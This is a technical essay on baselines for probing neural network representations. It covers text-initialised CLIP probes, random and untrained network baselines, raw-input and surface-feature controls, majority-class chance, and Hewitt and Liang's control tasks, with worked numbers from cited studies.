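Bensaid and colleagues treat the class name as one more noisy observation of what the class looks like. In their model, each class c has a true mean m_c. Its image vectors scatter around m_c with variance σ² in every direction, and its text vector t_c misses m_c by a random error with variance τ². Given n labelled images with average x̄_c, the best estimate of the class mean weights each source by its precision:

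m̂_c = (n·x̄_c + κ·t_c) / (n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ².

The class name therefore counts as κ extra images. κ is large when a class's images vary a lot but its name lies close to their centre. When different values of κ were tried in a classifier that picks the nearest estimated mean, the best value on validation images was 4 for CLIP and 8 for some other models.

The same model gives the rate at which the name loses its value. Without the text, the expected squared error of the estimated mean is σ²/n in each direction. With the text it is σ²/(n + κ). Subtracting one from the other gives the benefit of the text, σ²·κ/(n(n + κ)). For κ = 4:

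| Images per class | Share of the text in the estimate | Squared error removed by the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.80σ² |
| 5 | 44% | 0.089σ² |
| 20 | 17% | 0.0083σ² |
| 50 | 7% | 0.0015σ² |

Once n is well above κ, the share falls roughly as 1/n and the benefit as 1/n². The text can therefore still contribute 17% of the estimate when it has almost no effect on the error. The accuracy gains in *ELEVATER* shrink more slowly than the last column, so the model indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. It assumes that every class spreads equally in all directions, which real image features don't.

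Their probe, called TASP (for Text-As-Shot Probe), applies this idea to logistic regression. It minimises

average cross-entropy + (λ₀/2n)·‖W − W₀‖²,

where the average includes each class name as a training example with the weight of w images. The penalty preserves W₀ wherever the images say little about the weights. Its strength falls as 1/n, so it is one sixteenth as strong with 16 images per class as with one. On PE-Core-L, a newer and larger model with an image and a text encoder, they used w = 1 and λ₀ = 0.001 for all 11 datasets and every number of images. The probe scored 87.1% with one image per class and 91.4% with 16, compared with 83.8% for the zero-shot classifier.

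Dropping the text examples and keeping only the penalty gave nearly the same results, 87.2% and 91.4%. This is the L2 penalty towards the text weights that Radenovic and colleagues dismissed, but here the probe still learned from its labels. Bensaid and colleagues also ran CLAP, an earlier probe with a similar penalty, on the same features with its originally published settings, and it scored 84.7% and 89.4%. They conclude that the strength of the penalty matters more than its exact form.

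In *ELEVATER*, W₀ is only the point where training begins, so its effect depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Here it affects the result because it is part of what the probe minimises. Bensaid and colleagues run their solver until it converges and report that it reaches the same solution from different starting weights, so starting at W₀ would change nothing. As in TASP, W₀ is part of the problem that the probe of Radenovic and colleagues solves.

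Starting a probe from a text classifier can also lower its accuracy. Bensaid and colleagues tested DINOv2-L, an image encoder trained without text, with a text encoder that other researchers had later aligned to it using only 12 million captions. The text classifier alone was more than 20 points worse than a classifier built from the labelled images. The best κ was 1, and giving the class names as much weight as with CLIP lowered the accuracy. A researcher who copies a text weighting from one model to another could mistake this drop in accuracy for a weakness in the image features.

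### Class means as a start

A classifier can start from informed weights even when the model has no text encoder. In *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better*, Nayman, Golbert and colleagues (2022) set each class's row of weights to the average activation of its labelled training images. They began fine-tuning with this classifier because first training one from a random start would take several epochs and many settings. They don't compare its accuracy with that of a random start.

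They describe the result as an approximation to nearest-neighbour classification. More exactly, the probe can pick the class with the nearest mean if it has the right biases. The squared distance from an activation h to a class mean μ_c is

‖h‖² − 2h·μ_c + ‖μ_c‖².

In the squared distance ‖h − μ_c‖², the term ‖h‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest mean has the highest value of h·μ_c − ‖μ_c‖²/2. The probe's weights for class c are therefore μ_c, and its bias is −‖μ_c‖²/2. Leaving out the bias favours classes with long mean vectors. If the means are 1 and 3 on a single feature, an activation of 1.2 is much closer to the first, but its dot products are 1.2 and 3.6, so the probe predicts the second class. With biases of −0.5 and −4.5, the scores become 0.7 and −0.9, and the probe predicts the first. Scaling all the means to the same length also removes the need for a bias, but it can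 change which mean is nearest.

Starting a probe from class means affects its final weights much less than starting it from text weights. Each mean is a weighted sum of training activations, so it lies within their span. With squared error and no penalty, gradient descent from the class means therefore converges to the same weights as gradient descent from zero. Text weights usually lie partly outside the span, and this training leaves that part unchanged. Starting from class means can still save training time, and it can change the result if training stops early or uses a different loss, but the means contain no information that isn't already in the labelled images.

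The two sources can also be combined. With class means from CLIP's image features alone, Bensaid and colleagues' nearest-mean classifier had an average accuracy of 67.9% across 2 to 16 images per class. Adding the class names at the best κ raised the average to 73.8%. The classifier and image features are the same in both cases, so the 5.9-point gain comes from the text.

A class-mean start is fair to models with and without text encoders, because it can be computed for any model. The only extra precaution is to compute the means from the training images only, since including the test images would leak their labels into the probe before training begins.

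### What the score credits

The accuracy of a probe initialised from a text encoder's outputs depends on the image features, the labelled images and the text encoder. Its score is therefore not directly comparable to that of a randomly initialised probe, which doesn't use the text encoder.

Li and colleagues compare CLIP with an image classifier of the same architecture that has no text encoder. With five images per class, the classifier's probe scores 56.0% from a random start and CLIP's scores 65.4% from a text start. They take CLIP's advantage to suggest that it needs fewer labelled images. But with a random start CLIP scores 58.1%, so 7.3 points of its 9.4-point lead come from the class names, and the remaining 2.1 are within the spread across training draws. (The other model's probe also has 768 features to CLIP's 512, so even this comparison isn't fully matched.)

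The choice of starting weights can even reverse the ranking of two models. Bensaid and colleagues report that, with one image per class, TASP on CLIP gets 71.1%, while a probe on DINOv3, which has no text encoder in this test, gets 62.0%. DINOv3 leads by 78.9% to 76.5% with four images per class, and by 86.2% to 81.4% with 16. When neither probe uses text, DINOv3 leads even with one image per class, by 62.0% to 45.8%. The 45.8% comes from earlier papers, which may have tuned their probes differently, but tuning is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 points. CLIP's lead at one image per class reflects its use of class names, and is weak evidence of which model has the more separable image features.

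The text weights can also bring in knowledge from outside the model. Li and colleagues sometimes add a dictionary definition, or a description written by GPT-3, to the class name before encoding the text. A better definition could raise the probe's score without any change to the image encoder, text encoder or labelled images.

Starting a probe from the text encoder's output is legitimate if the question is how well the whole model adapts to a new task. Someone who wants to sort photographs of aircraft has the class names and the text encoder, and would be foolish not to use them. Li and colleagues recommend text starts as the standard for models like CLIP for this reason, and argue that random starts don't use the models' full capacity. I think they're right if the goal is to measure adaptation. A random start instead measures how much can be learned from a few labelled images when only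 the image features are available.

Text starts are also acceptable for the narrower claim that classes can be linearly decoded from the image features, because decodability doesn't depend on where the classifier's weights came from. If a probe with a text start reaches 65% on new images, a linear classifier with that accuracy exists, and the 58% from a random start was an underestimate caused by poor fitting. Text starts are a problem when comparing models, though. DINOv3's features may also allow a much better classifier than its one-image probe, but DINOv3 has no text encoder to supply the starting weights.

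This is only partly outside help, because CLIP's image encoder was itself trained to match text. A class name's embedding is close to images of its class partly because of the image features. This property is closer to alignment with the head, which the text encoder supplies, than to decodability.

### The three scores to compare

A result from a pretrained start needs at least three scores from the same test images:

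1. the score at W₀, before any training;
2. the score after training from W₀;
3. the score after training from zero, on the same labelled examples.

In *ELEVATER*, CLIP's text classifier scores 56.6% without training. With five labelled images per class, a probe started from that classifier's weights reaches 65.4%, and a probe started from random weights, used here in place of a zero start, reaches 58.1%. The text-started probe beats both, so neither the class names nor the labelled images could have produced its accuracy alone. With all the images, both probes reach 78.4%, so the start no longer matters. If the text-started probe had scored about the same as the untrained classifier, almost all of its accuracy would have come from the text classifier, however high it was.

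A single accuracy figure doesn't show these differences. TASP reaches 87.1% on PE-Core-L with one image per class, but 83.8% was already achievable with no labelled images. We'd also need the third score to know how much that one image per class could achieve without the class names.

In *ELEVATER*, the text start adds 7.3 points to the score of a probe trained on five images per class and nothing to the score of one trained on all the images. Because the value of the start always depends on the amount of data, the differences between the scores aren't separate contributions that add up to a total. The comparison should therefore cover several training set sizes, including the smallest one the researcher makes a claim about.

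The labelled examples must be the same because the choice of five images can matter as much as the starting weights. Each of the two trained probes should also have its own search over learning rates and penalties, with the same number of settings. A learning rate that works for small corrections to a good classifier may be too low to train one from zero, and the third score would then exaggerate the benefit of W₀.

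To train a probe like TASP from zero, the researcher has to make the penalty pull towards zero instead of W₀ and remove the class names from the training examples. Moving only the solver's starting point to zero, with W₀ still in the penalty, would give the same probe again, and the researcher might conclude that the text had no effect. If the probe uses a limit on distance, as in the probe of Radenovic and colleagues, the researcher has to centre the limit on zero and tune δ again, because a limit that allows small corrections to W₀ may be too tight to learn a classifier from zero.

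## Random networks and raw inputs as baselines

Starting a probe from zero removes the help of a pretrained classifier, but the probe can still score well on a network that has learned nothing about the property. To find out how much of a score this could explain, researchers keep the probe, its training procedure and the labels, and replace the activations with something else. They commonly use these replacements:

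| Replacement | What it keeps | What a higher score on the real activations rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | The number of features and their typical size | That the score comes from class frequencies or lucky patterns in noise |
| Raw input (pixels or token embeddings) | The whole input, before any layer processes it | That a linear classifier would do as well without the network's layers |
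| Surface features, such as word counts | A few simple properties of the input | That those properties explain the score |
| The same architecture with random weights | The input and the network's structure | That the architecture makes the property readable without training |

### Random vectors

Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, labelled 5,088 tokens from the opening chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "others". A linear probe on BERT's last layer reached 94% accuracy. The same probe reached 47% on random vectors with the same number of features and standard deviation as BERT's activations.

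This comparison overstates BERT's advantage. About 70% of the tokens belong to "others", so a classifier that always predicts "others" would beat the random-vector probe by 23 points. The random-vector probe scored lower because Bei and colleagues weighted errors on causality tokens about 150 times as heavily as errors on "others". Recall averaged over the five classes is a fairer measure, since a classifier that always predicts the same class gets only 0.20, while the BERT probe got 0.83.

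Bei and colleagues also drew a new random vector for every token, so two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors. A probe could beat this baseline just by recognising words. The 25 causality tokens include only seven different words, and 17 of the 25 are "for" or "therefore". Giving each word its usual label would probably get "therefore" right without BERT, but not "for", which is rarely causal.

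Drawing one random vector per word and reusing it at every occurrence gives a much stronger baseline. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this for part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. Their probe, a small nonlinear network, scored about 90.2% on the random vectors, close to the 89.9% from giving each word its most frequent tag. The random vectors contain no grammar, but each one identifies its word, so the probe can learn that word's usual tag.

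Random vectors can also keep more information than the researcher intended. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) replaced sentence vectors with random ones of the same dimension, because a probe's chance of separating the classes by luck depends on the number of features. In one version, they also matched each random vector's length to that of the vector it replaced. On averaged GloVe word vectors, a probe for the number of words in a sentence had an AUC of 0.948. This fell to 0.500 with fully random vectors, but only to 0.548 with random vectors that kept the original vector lengths. The average of many word vectors tends to be shorter than the average of a few, which may be why the lengths still helped the probe. Matching the overall standard deviation, as Bei and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

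### Raw inputs and surface features

In a personal blog post, *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative adjectives in Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. The probe classified all 48 held-out prompts correctly at the embedding layer, before the model had done any computation. None of the held-out adjectives had appeared in training, and a random-label control did not reveal a problem. But the embeddings of "glorious" and "wonderful" are close together, so a probe that has learned one can classify the other. The 100% accuracy at later layers therefore doesn't show that those layers compute sentiment.

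Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. The probe's accuracy was 50% at the embedding layer, 88% at layer 5 and 100% by layer 8. A probe on averaged embeddings can't solve this task, because each word adds a fixed amount to its score. Ignoring the rest of the sentence, this means that

score(wonderful) + score(not terrible) = score(terrible) + score(not wonderful).

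Both sides contain the same words, so the two scores on the left cannot both be positive while the two on the right are both negative, as a perfect probe would require. A probe could still get three of the four combinations right, so if they are equally common, only a score above 75% shows that the layers have combined the words. Leung's probe passed 75% at layer 5.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a more elaborate property, the latitude and longitude of places. Earlier work had predicted these coordinates from a language model's activations, as possible evidence that the model has a map of the world. The paper repeated this on Pythia-160m and found that the token embeddings of the place names alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Places in the same region often have similar names, which could explain part of this.

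Token embeddings already reflect the model's training, but surface features can be computed from the text alone, so comparing a probe against them also tests whether it needs the model at all. The moral-judgment probes in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* have to beat a classifier on word counts (weighted so that common words count less) by at least 10 points on the harder version of the task. This is a sensible check, but if word counts already gave 92% accuracy, even a perfect probe would fail it.

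Surface features matter most when a researcher compares two collections of text. *Excess Separability* deals with benchmark contamination, where a model's training data included the questions later used to test it. Researchers can try to detect this by training a probe to separate suspect questions from ones the model has never seen. But the probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topics and dates. The paper's baseline combines averaged token embeddings, short character sequences, counts of features such as digits and punctuation, and the probabilities a different model assigns to the text. The obvious measure of contamination is then the probe's accuracy minus the baseline's.

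That subtraction can produce false positives when the baseline has many more features than the activations. In simulations with no contamination and 96 features per activation, the test used the largest gap at any layer. It falsely detected contamination 3% of the time with a 96-feature baseline and 98.8% of the time with a 1,200-feature baseline. The larger baseline was less accurate (57.0% instead of 65.2%) because the same number of examples had to determine many more weights. A researcher who adds more controls to be careful could therefore weaken the baseline and get a false result.

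The paper avoids this by comparing layers. It weights each layer's accuracy so that the weights add up to zero, which cancels out any baseline that is the same at every layer. However, surface differences can become easier or harder to read with depth. In Pythia models, accuracy on the control comparisons varied by up to 29.1 points across layers. The paper therefore estimates this variation with depth by splitting the unseen questions into two groups and training probes to tell the groups apart.

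The estimate was very noisy. Across repeated splits, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the distribution the paper used to test significance. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value of the one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The correction may have prevented a false alarm, but the corrected method also found nothing in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose, so it has not yet been shown to detect real contamination.

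### Why an untrained network scores above chance

Alain and Bengio put probes before and after each operation in a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. While its weights were still random, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The largest improvement came at the first ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

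A random layer without a ReLU can't make more classes linearly separable. If R is the layer's matrix, a probe on its output computes W(Rh) = (WR)h, which is already a linear probe on h. The ReLU changes this. Suppose class A has inputs −2 and 2 on a single feature, while class B has 0. No single cut-off separates them. Two ReLU units with random weights of 0.7 and −1.3 give these outputs:

| Input | Class | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
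|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | A | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

A cut-off of 1 on the sum now separates the classes. This only requires at least one positive and one negative random weight, and ten random units fail to provide both in one of every 512 draws on average. Random layers can therefore help a linear probe by spreading the input over many nonlinear features, even if the network has learned nothing about digits.

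For language, the more important reason is that the identity of the words survives. Zhang and Bowman compared trained LSTMs (networks that read a sentence one word at a time) with untrained ones. Besides parts of speech, they tested CCG supertags, 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with those around it. They also varied how much of the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the probe could train on. The table gives the first layer of the better of two untrained networks and the best layer of any bidirectional language model:

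| Task | Probe data used | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained LSTM | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| CCG supertag | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| CCG supertag | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| CCG supertag | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

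When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network scored higher than a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, so its activations must have contained information about the surrounding words too. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe memorised combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. This would take many examples, and the untrained network's score did fall sharply when the probe was trained on fewer.

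They tested the explanation by training probes to identify a nearby word from a single activation. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained one. Training had apparently discarded some detail about individual words while making grammatical categories easier to read.

With 1% of the data, the untrained LSTM's part-of-speech score was lower than the 79.5% from its own random word vectors. Mixing in the neighbouring words probably made the current word harder for the probe to recognise, and there were too few examples for the added context to help. Either the raw input or the untrained network can therefore be the harder baseline to beat, depending on the amount of data.

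Untrained versions of newer language models also score above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful features in a model's individual dimensions instead of training probes. On a scale where 0.50 is chance, untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B scored 0.608, 0.603 and 0.679, while the trained models scored 0.801, 0.763 and 0.844. The paper attributes the untrained models' scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. However, it used only one random seed, and selecting the best of many dimensions could also raise a score above 0.50.

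### Building a fair untrained network

The easiest untrained network to justify is the trained model at its initial weights, if the developer has released them. Otherwise, a researcher can draw new weights with the architecture's usual initialisation. But training changes both the size and the arrangement of the weights, so a freshly initialised network differs from the trained one in both respects.

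Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared several random baselines for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders rather than probes. One baseline used the models' original weights from before training. Another replaced each trained weight matrix with random values drawn with the same mean and variance. The second baseline gave results closer to those of the trained models, and Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because it preserves the size of the weights.

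The size of each random block's output matters because residual connections add it to the token embedding. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and 24 random blocks each add a vector of length 0.1 in an unrelated direction. The squared length is then about 1 + 24 × 0.01 = 1.24, and the embedding accounts for 81% of it. If each block adds a vector of length 1 instead, the embedding accounts for only 4%. A paper could describe both networks as "randomly initialised", although the first is close to a raw-input baseline and the second transforms its input heavily.

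*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), which isn't a probing study, treats this scale as a setting to vary, with a default standard deviation of 0.02, the usual starting value for the architectures it studies. A probing study could vary it too and report whether the baseline's score changes.

Another option is to shuffle the entries within each trained matrix. This keeps every value, including any unusually large weights that a Gaussian draw with the same variance would probably lack. The activations may still differ in size from the trained network's, because their size also depends on how the weights line up with their inputs. The researcher should therefore rescale the features of both networks in the same way before training the probes.

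The researcher also has to decide whether to keep the trained token embeddings. Comparing the trained model with one that keeps them and randomises only the later layers measures what those layers learned, while randomising the embeddings too measures what the whole model learned. *No Training Required* (2019) combined pretrained word vectors with random projections or random recurrent networks and got surprisingly good sentence representations. A researcher testing a trained sentence encoder would need this baseline to show that the encoder adds anything to the word vectors.

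*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trains the token embeddings along with the classifier on the probing task, for both the pretrained and the random transformer. Both then have the same number of trainable weights, so any difference must come from the frozen blocks. But this is not an ordinary probe, because the embeddings can adapt to the task and to the frozen blocks. Heap and colleagues cite work by Zhong and Andreas (2024) in which random transformers learned surprising algorithms when only their embeddings were trained. A random baseline with trained embeddings could be much stronger than one with fixed embeddings.

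The Pythia experiment on place names shows why a random network with trained embeddings shouldn't replace the raw-input baseline. Passing the embeddings through random blocks lowered R² from about 0.45 to 0.38 by the last layer, so a layer could beat the random network without beating the embeddings. The pretrained model's final layers beat the random networks by about 25 standard deviations, but that figure is a poor guide to the size of the improvement, because scores can vary very little between random networks.

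A random network can be unusually good or bad by luck, so one draw isn't always enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099. Each random network should be a separate draw of the weights, not a repeated probe fit on a single draw. Fewer draws are needed when the gap is large. When probed for parts of speech in the first layer, Zhang and Bowman's two untrained networks differed by at most 0.1 points, while the trained model led by at least 3.2 points.

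The paper also lists a random rotation of the trained activations as a possible baseline. This doesn't work for a linear probe with a ridge penalty, because the probe's weights can rotate with the activations and give exactly the same score. Rotation can therefore test only how well the activations align with the network's own head.

### Does a strong baseline hide what the network learned?

When an untrained network scores highly, training can add few points, but its effect can still be seen in the share of errors it removes. In Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech test, the untrained network scored 93.8%, which left at most 6.2 points to gain. With all the probe data, the best language model gained 3.2 points, cutting the untrained network's errors by 52%. On CCG supertags, a gain of 7.7 points cut errors by 53%. The gain in points was more than twice as large on supertags, but the reduction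 in errors was about the same.

Error reduction assumes that 100% accuracy is possible, which may not be true if some labels are wrong. It also becomes unstable when the baseline is almost perfect, since a few test examples can then make up a large share of the remaining errors.

A researcher can widen the gap between the trained and untrained networks by giving the probe less data. With 1% of the examples, the language model's lead on parts of speech grew to 20.3 points, and it made 80% fewer errors than the untrained network. But the result then supports a different claim, because a score from very little data also depends on how many examples the probe needs to learn to read the tag, while a score from plenty of data is closer to measuring whether it can read the tag at all. Choosing only the amount of data that gives the largest gap would exaggerate the effect of training.

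Changing what the probe reads can also help separate trained from untrained networks. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, tested whether speech models represent phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. For a model trained to match images with spoken captions, probe results differed little between the trained and untrained networks when the probe read a single moment of speech. They differed clearly when the probe used the whole utterance to predict which phonemes it contained. Chrupała and colleagues consider this separation desirable in a method. That is reasonable if we already know that training changed how the network represents phonemes, but if the experiment is meant to find that out, choosing the method with the larger gap partly assumes the answer.

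A deeper problem with treating the gap as the amount learned is that two networks can get similar scores in different ways. Zhang and Bowman's trained networks were worse than the untrained ones at identifying neighbouring words but usually better at tagging, so their probes probably relied less on memorised word combinations. Subtracting the untrained score would remove credit for tags that the trained network represents in a more useful form, just because a probe on the untrained network could memorise them.

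The same caution applies to a gap that isn't statistically significant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared BERT with 100 randomly reinitialised copies on the sentiment of film reviews. Every layer of the trained model easily beat random guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. With only 1,000 sentences, the test could have missed a modest advantage. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The paper points out that the other layers still contain part-of-speech information, much of which was already in the token embeddings. The baseline therefore counts against the claim that these layers computed the information, even though a probe can decode it from them.

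When a probe on the raw input already scores 100%, as with Leung's adjectives, no analysis of the same scores can show what the later layers add, so the researcher needs a different label. Leung's negation task lowered the embedding layer's score to 50%, which left room for later layers to improve on it. But the task tests a narrower ability, so the result doesn't show whether those layers do anything useful with sentiment when the adjective alone gives the answer.

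## Chance level, random labels and random probe weights

A researcher can also keep the activations and either give the probe random labels or leave its weights random. The resulting score shows how accurate the probe can appear without having learned the property being tested, and on a two-class problem it is often well above 50%.

### Chance and the majority class

Guessing uniformly among k classes gives an expected accuracy of 1/k, however common each class is. Always predicting the most common class does better whenever the classes are unequal. Suppose a test set has 900 true statements and 100 false ones. Uniform guessing gets 50% on average, guessing "true" at random 90% of the time gets 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), and always saying "true" gets 90%. Papers could reasonably call either of the first two figures chance, but a probe can get 90% by learning only which class is more common.

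Accuracy can also rank probes badly on such data. Suppose one probe correctly classifies 890 of the true statements and 20 of the false ones, for an accuracy of 91%. Another correctly classifies 765 of the true statements and 85 of the false ones, for an accuracy of 85%. The second probe has lower accuracy than the majority baseline but is over four times as likely as the first to recognise a false statement. If we average the accuracy on the two classes instead, the probes get 59% and 85%, and always saying "true" gets 50%. The baseline must use the same metric as the probe, and the researcher should pick the majority class from the training labels.

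*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports both baselines for GPT-2. In one task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, a logistic regression probe got 81.2%, which is 31 points above uniform chance but only 2.9 points above the majority-class score of 78.3%. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the probe got exactly the majority-class score, presumably because it had learned to give the same answer every time.

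Some baselines fall below chance. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a claim by Marks and Tegmark (2023) that a language model's activations contain directions that separate true statements from false ones, even when the statements are negated. It trains classifiers on the wording alone, which score close to 0.5 on most of the datasets. (The network's architecture doesn't supply the answer either: in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes on a randomly initialised Llama-3.1-8B had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58, against 1.0 on the pretrained model.)

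A wording classifier trained on statements about cities and tested on negated ones had an accuracy of only 0.35, because cues that were associated with truth in the first set were associated with falsehood in the second. Random guessing would beat this baseline by 15 points, so *How High Is 0.6?* also compares the published probes with 0.5. The probes transferred substantially better than the wording classifier.

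### One random label per word

A probe can beat the majority class by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how easily it could do this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, on activations from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. The control task works like this:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
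2. Draw one tag at random for each word, using the frequencies of the real tags.
3. Relabel every occurrence of the word with that tag, in both the training and the test sentences. If "cat" draws "verb", every "cat" is a verb.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels.
5. Subtract its accuracy on the test sentences from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

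The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. It can do no better than chance on words that never appeared in training.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
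| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Even a linear probe can memorise a lot. Memorising a few common words can raise accuracy considerably, because accuracy counts every occurrence and those words make up much of any text. The nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its advantage on the real task could easily come from memorising. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 lowers accuracy on the real tags by only 0.2 points, which suggests that a few directions are enough to read them.

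The control accuracy of 71.2% shows how much arbitrary information about words this probe can learn from these activations. It is only indirect evidence of how the probe solves the real task, and it is not the part of the 97.2% that comes from memorising. Memorising works much better for real tags than for random ones, because when the probe confuses two similar words, the usual tag of one is often right for the other. In Zhang and Bowman's data, giving each word its most frequent tag was about 90% accurate.

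Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gives higher accuracy than the second on the real tags (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but the second gives higher selectivity (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher because words are easier to identify from it.

Zero isn't a natural threshold for selectivity, though. In another of their tasks, the probe must find each word's grammatical parent, which can be any word in the sentence. The control task gives each word one of three fixed rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The control has far fewer possible answers per word, so the negative value doesn't show that the probe found no grammar in the activations.

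### Labels shuffled for each example

A researcher can also give every *example* its own random label, so that "cat" may be labelled a verb in one sentence and an adjective in the next. Remembering a label for "cat" then doesn't help on new sentences, so any probe will score around chance on them, whatever its capacity to memorise. Training accuracy would show that capacity, but a chance-level test score is no evidence that the original probe wasn't memorising words.

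Fixing the labels by word has the same limitation when no word appears in both the training and test sets. In Leung's sentiment experiment, all the test adjectives were new, so the random-label control could hardly have scored above chance, and its failure to reveal a problem was uninformative.

Shuffling by example can instead help check whether a score could be luck. In a permutation test, the researcher repeats the whole analysis many times, reshuffling the labels each time. The p-value has the same form as in the test against random networks, with shuffles in place of networks.

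A random-label test has to repeat every choice the researcher made by looking at scores, such as which layer to report. On 100 balanced test examples, random guessing gets 60 or more right 2.8% of the time. If a researcher reports the best of 24 layers, and the layers' scores are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 60% by luck is about 50%. Real layers give correlated scores, so the true chance is lower and hard to calculate. Shuffling the labels and choosing the best layer again each time accounts for the correlation.

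A significant result in a random-label test means only that the activations and the labels are related. A probe on raw pixels could pass the same test, which is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* randomises the network instead of the labels.

The test also goes wrong if the researcher shuffles the wrong unit. Suppose a dataset has 50 scans from each of 20 patients, half of whom are ill, and a random split puts scans of every patient in both the training and the test set. A probe that can tell the patients apart will get 100% without detecting the illness. If the researcher shuffles the labels scan by scan, the shuffled probes get about 50%, and the result looks overwhelmingly significant. Shuffling patient by patient, so that all 50 scans of a patient keep a common label, lets the shuffled probes get 100% too, which removes the apparent evidence that the original probe detects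 the illness. Hewitt and Liang's control task similarly gives every occurrence of a word the same random label.

### Objections to the control task

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task tests only memory, so choosing probes by selectivity penalises probes that memorise well. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 3% of the test words are new and the most common tag is correct for 13% of those, the table gets 97.4% right without any trained weights. Memorising words is a large part of learning a language, so they see no reason to prefer a probe that does it badly. They also point out that the control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same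 tag in the control task.

They propose changing the features and keeping the real labels. A control function c replaces each activation R with a fixed vector for its word, which contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. The gain from context is then

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R),

where H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the tag T, in bits, that remains once the activation is known. They estimate the two terms from the cross-entropies of two separately trained nonlinear probes. For English, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remain with fastText, a set of pretrained word vectors, and 0.23 bits with a multilingual BERT. The gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty that the tag starts with. BERT had a positive gain over fastText in only five of the 11 languages they tested.

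The true gain can't be negative, because the activation determines the word vector, so the six negative estimates must come from imperfectly fitted probes. The estimate also depends heavily on the control function. In Basque, the gain is −0.06 bits over fastText but +0.44 bits over randomly initialised vectors that only identify the word. A fastText vector contains no more information than the word's identity, so the difference must arise because it is easier to fit a probe to fastText vectors. Gain therefore depends on fitting at least as much as selectivity does.

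Pimentel and colleagues also argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because a probe's cross-entropy overestimates the remaining uncertainty about the tags, and the best probe overestimates it least. This is right if the goal is to measure information. But they prove that BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence itself, as long as different sentences never produce the same activations. A perfect probe would then reveal only facts about English, not about BERT. Researchers usually choose a linear probe because they want to know how accessible the information is, and Pimentel and colleagues agree that the field needs a proper definition of accessibility.

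The two criteria may differ less in practice than in theory. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) found them nearly equivalent for choosing a probe. Both compare the probe's result on the real task with a result that depends only on knowing the word.

Another objection is that control accuracy depends partly on how well the activations identify the words. The probe's capacity to memorise also affects it, but that capacity is the same on any network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran a part-of-speech control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. With random weights, control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a logistic regression probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a nonlinear probe.

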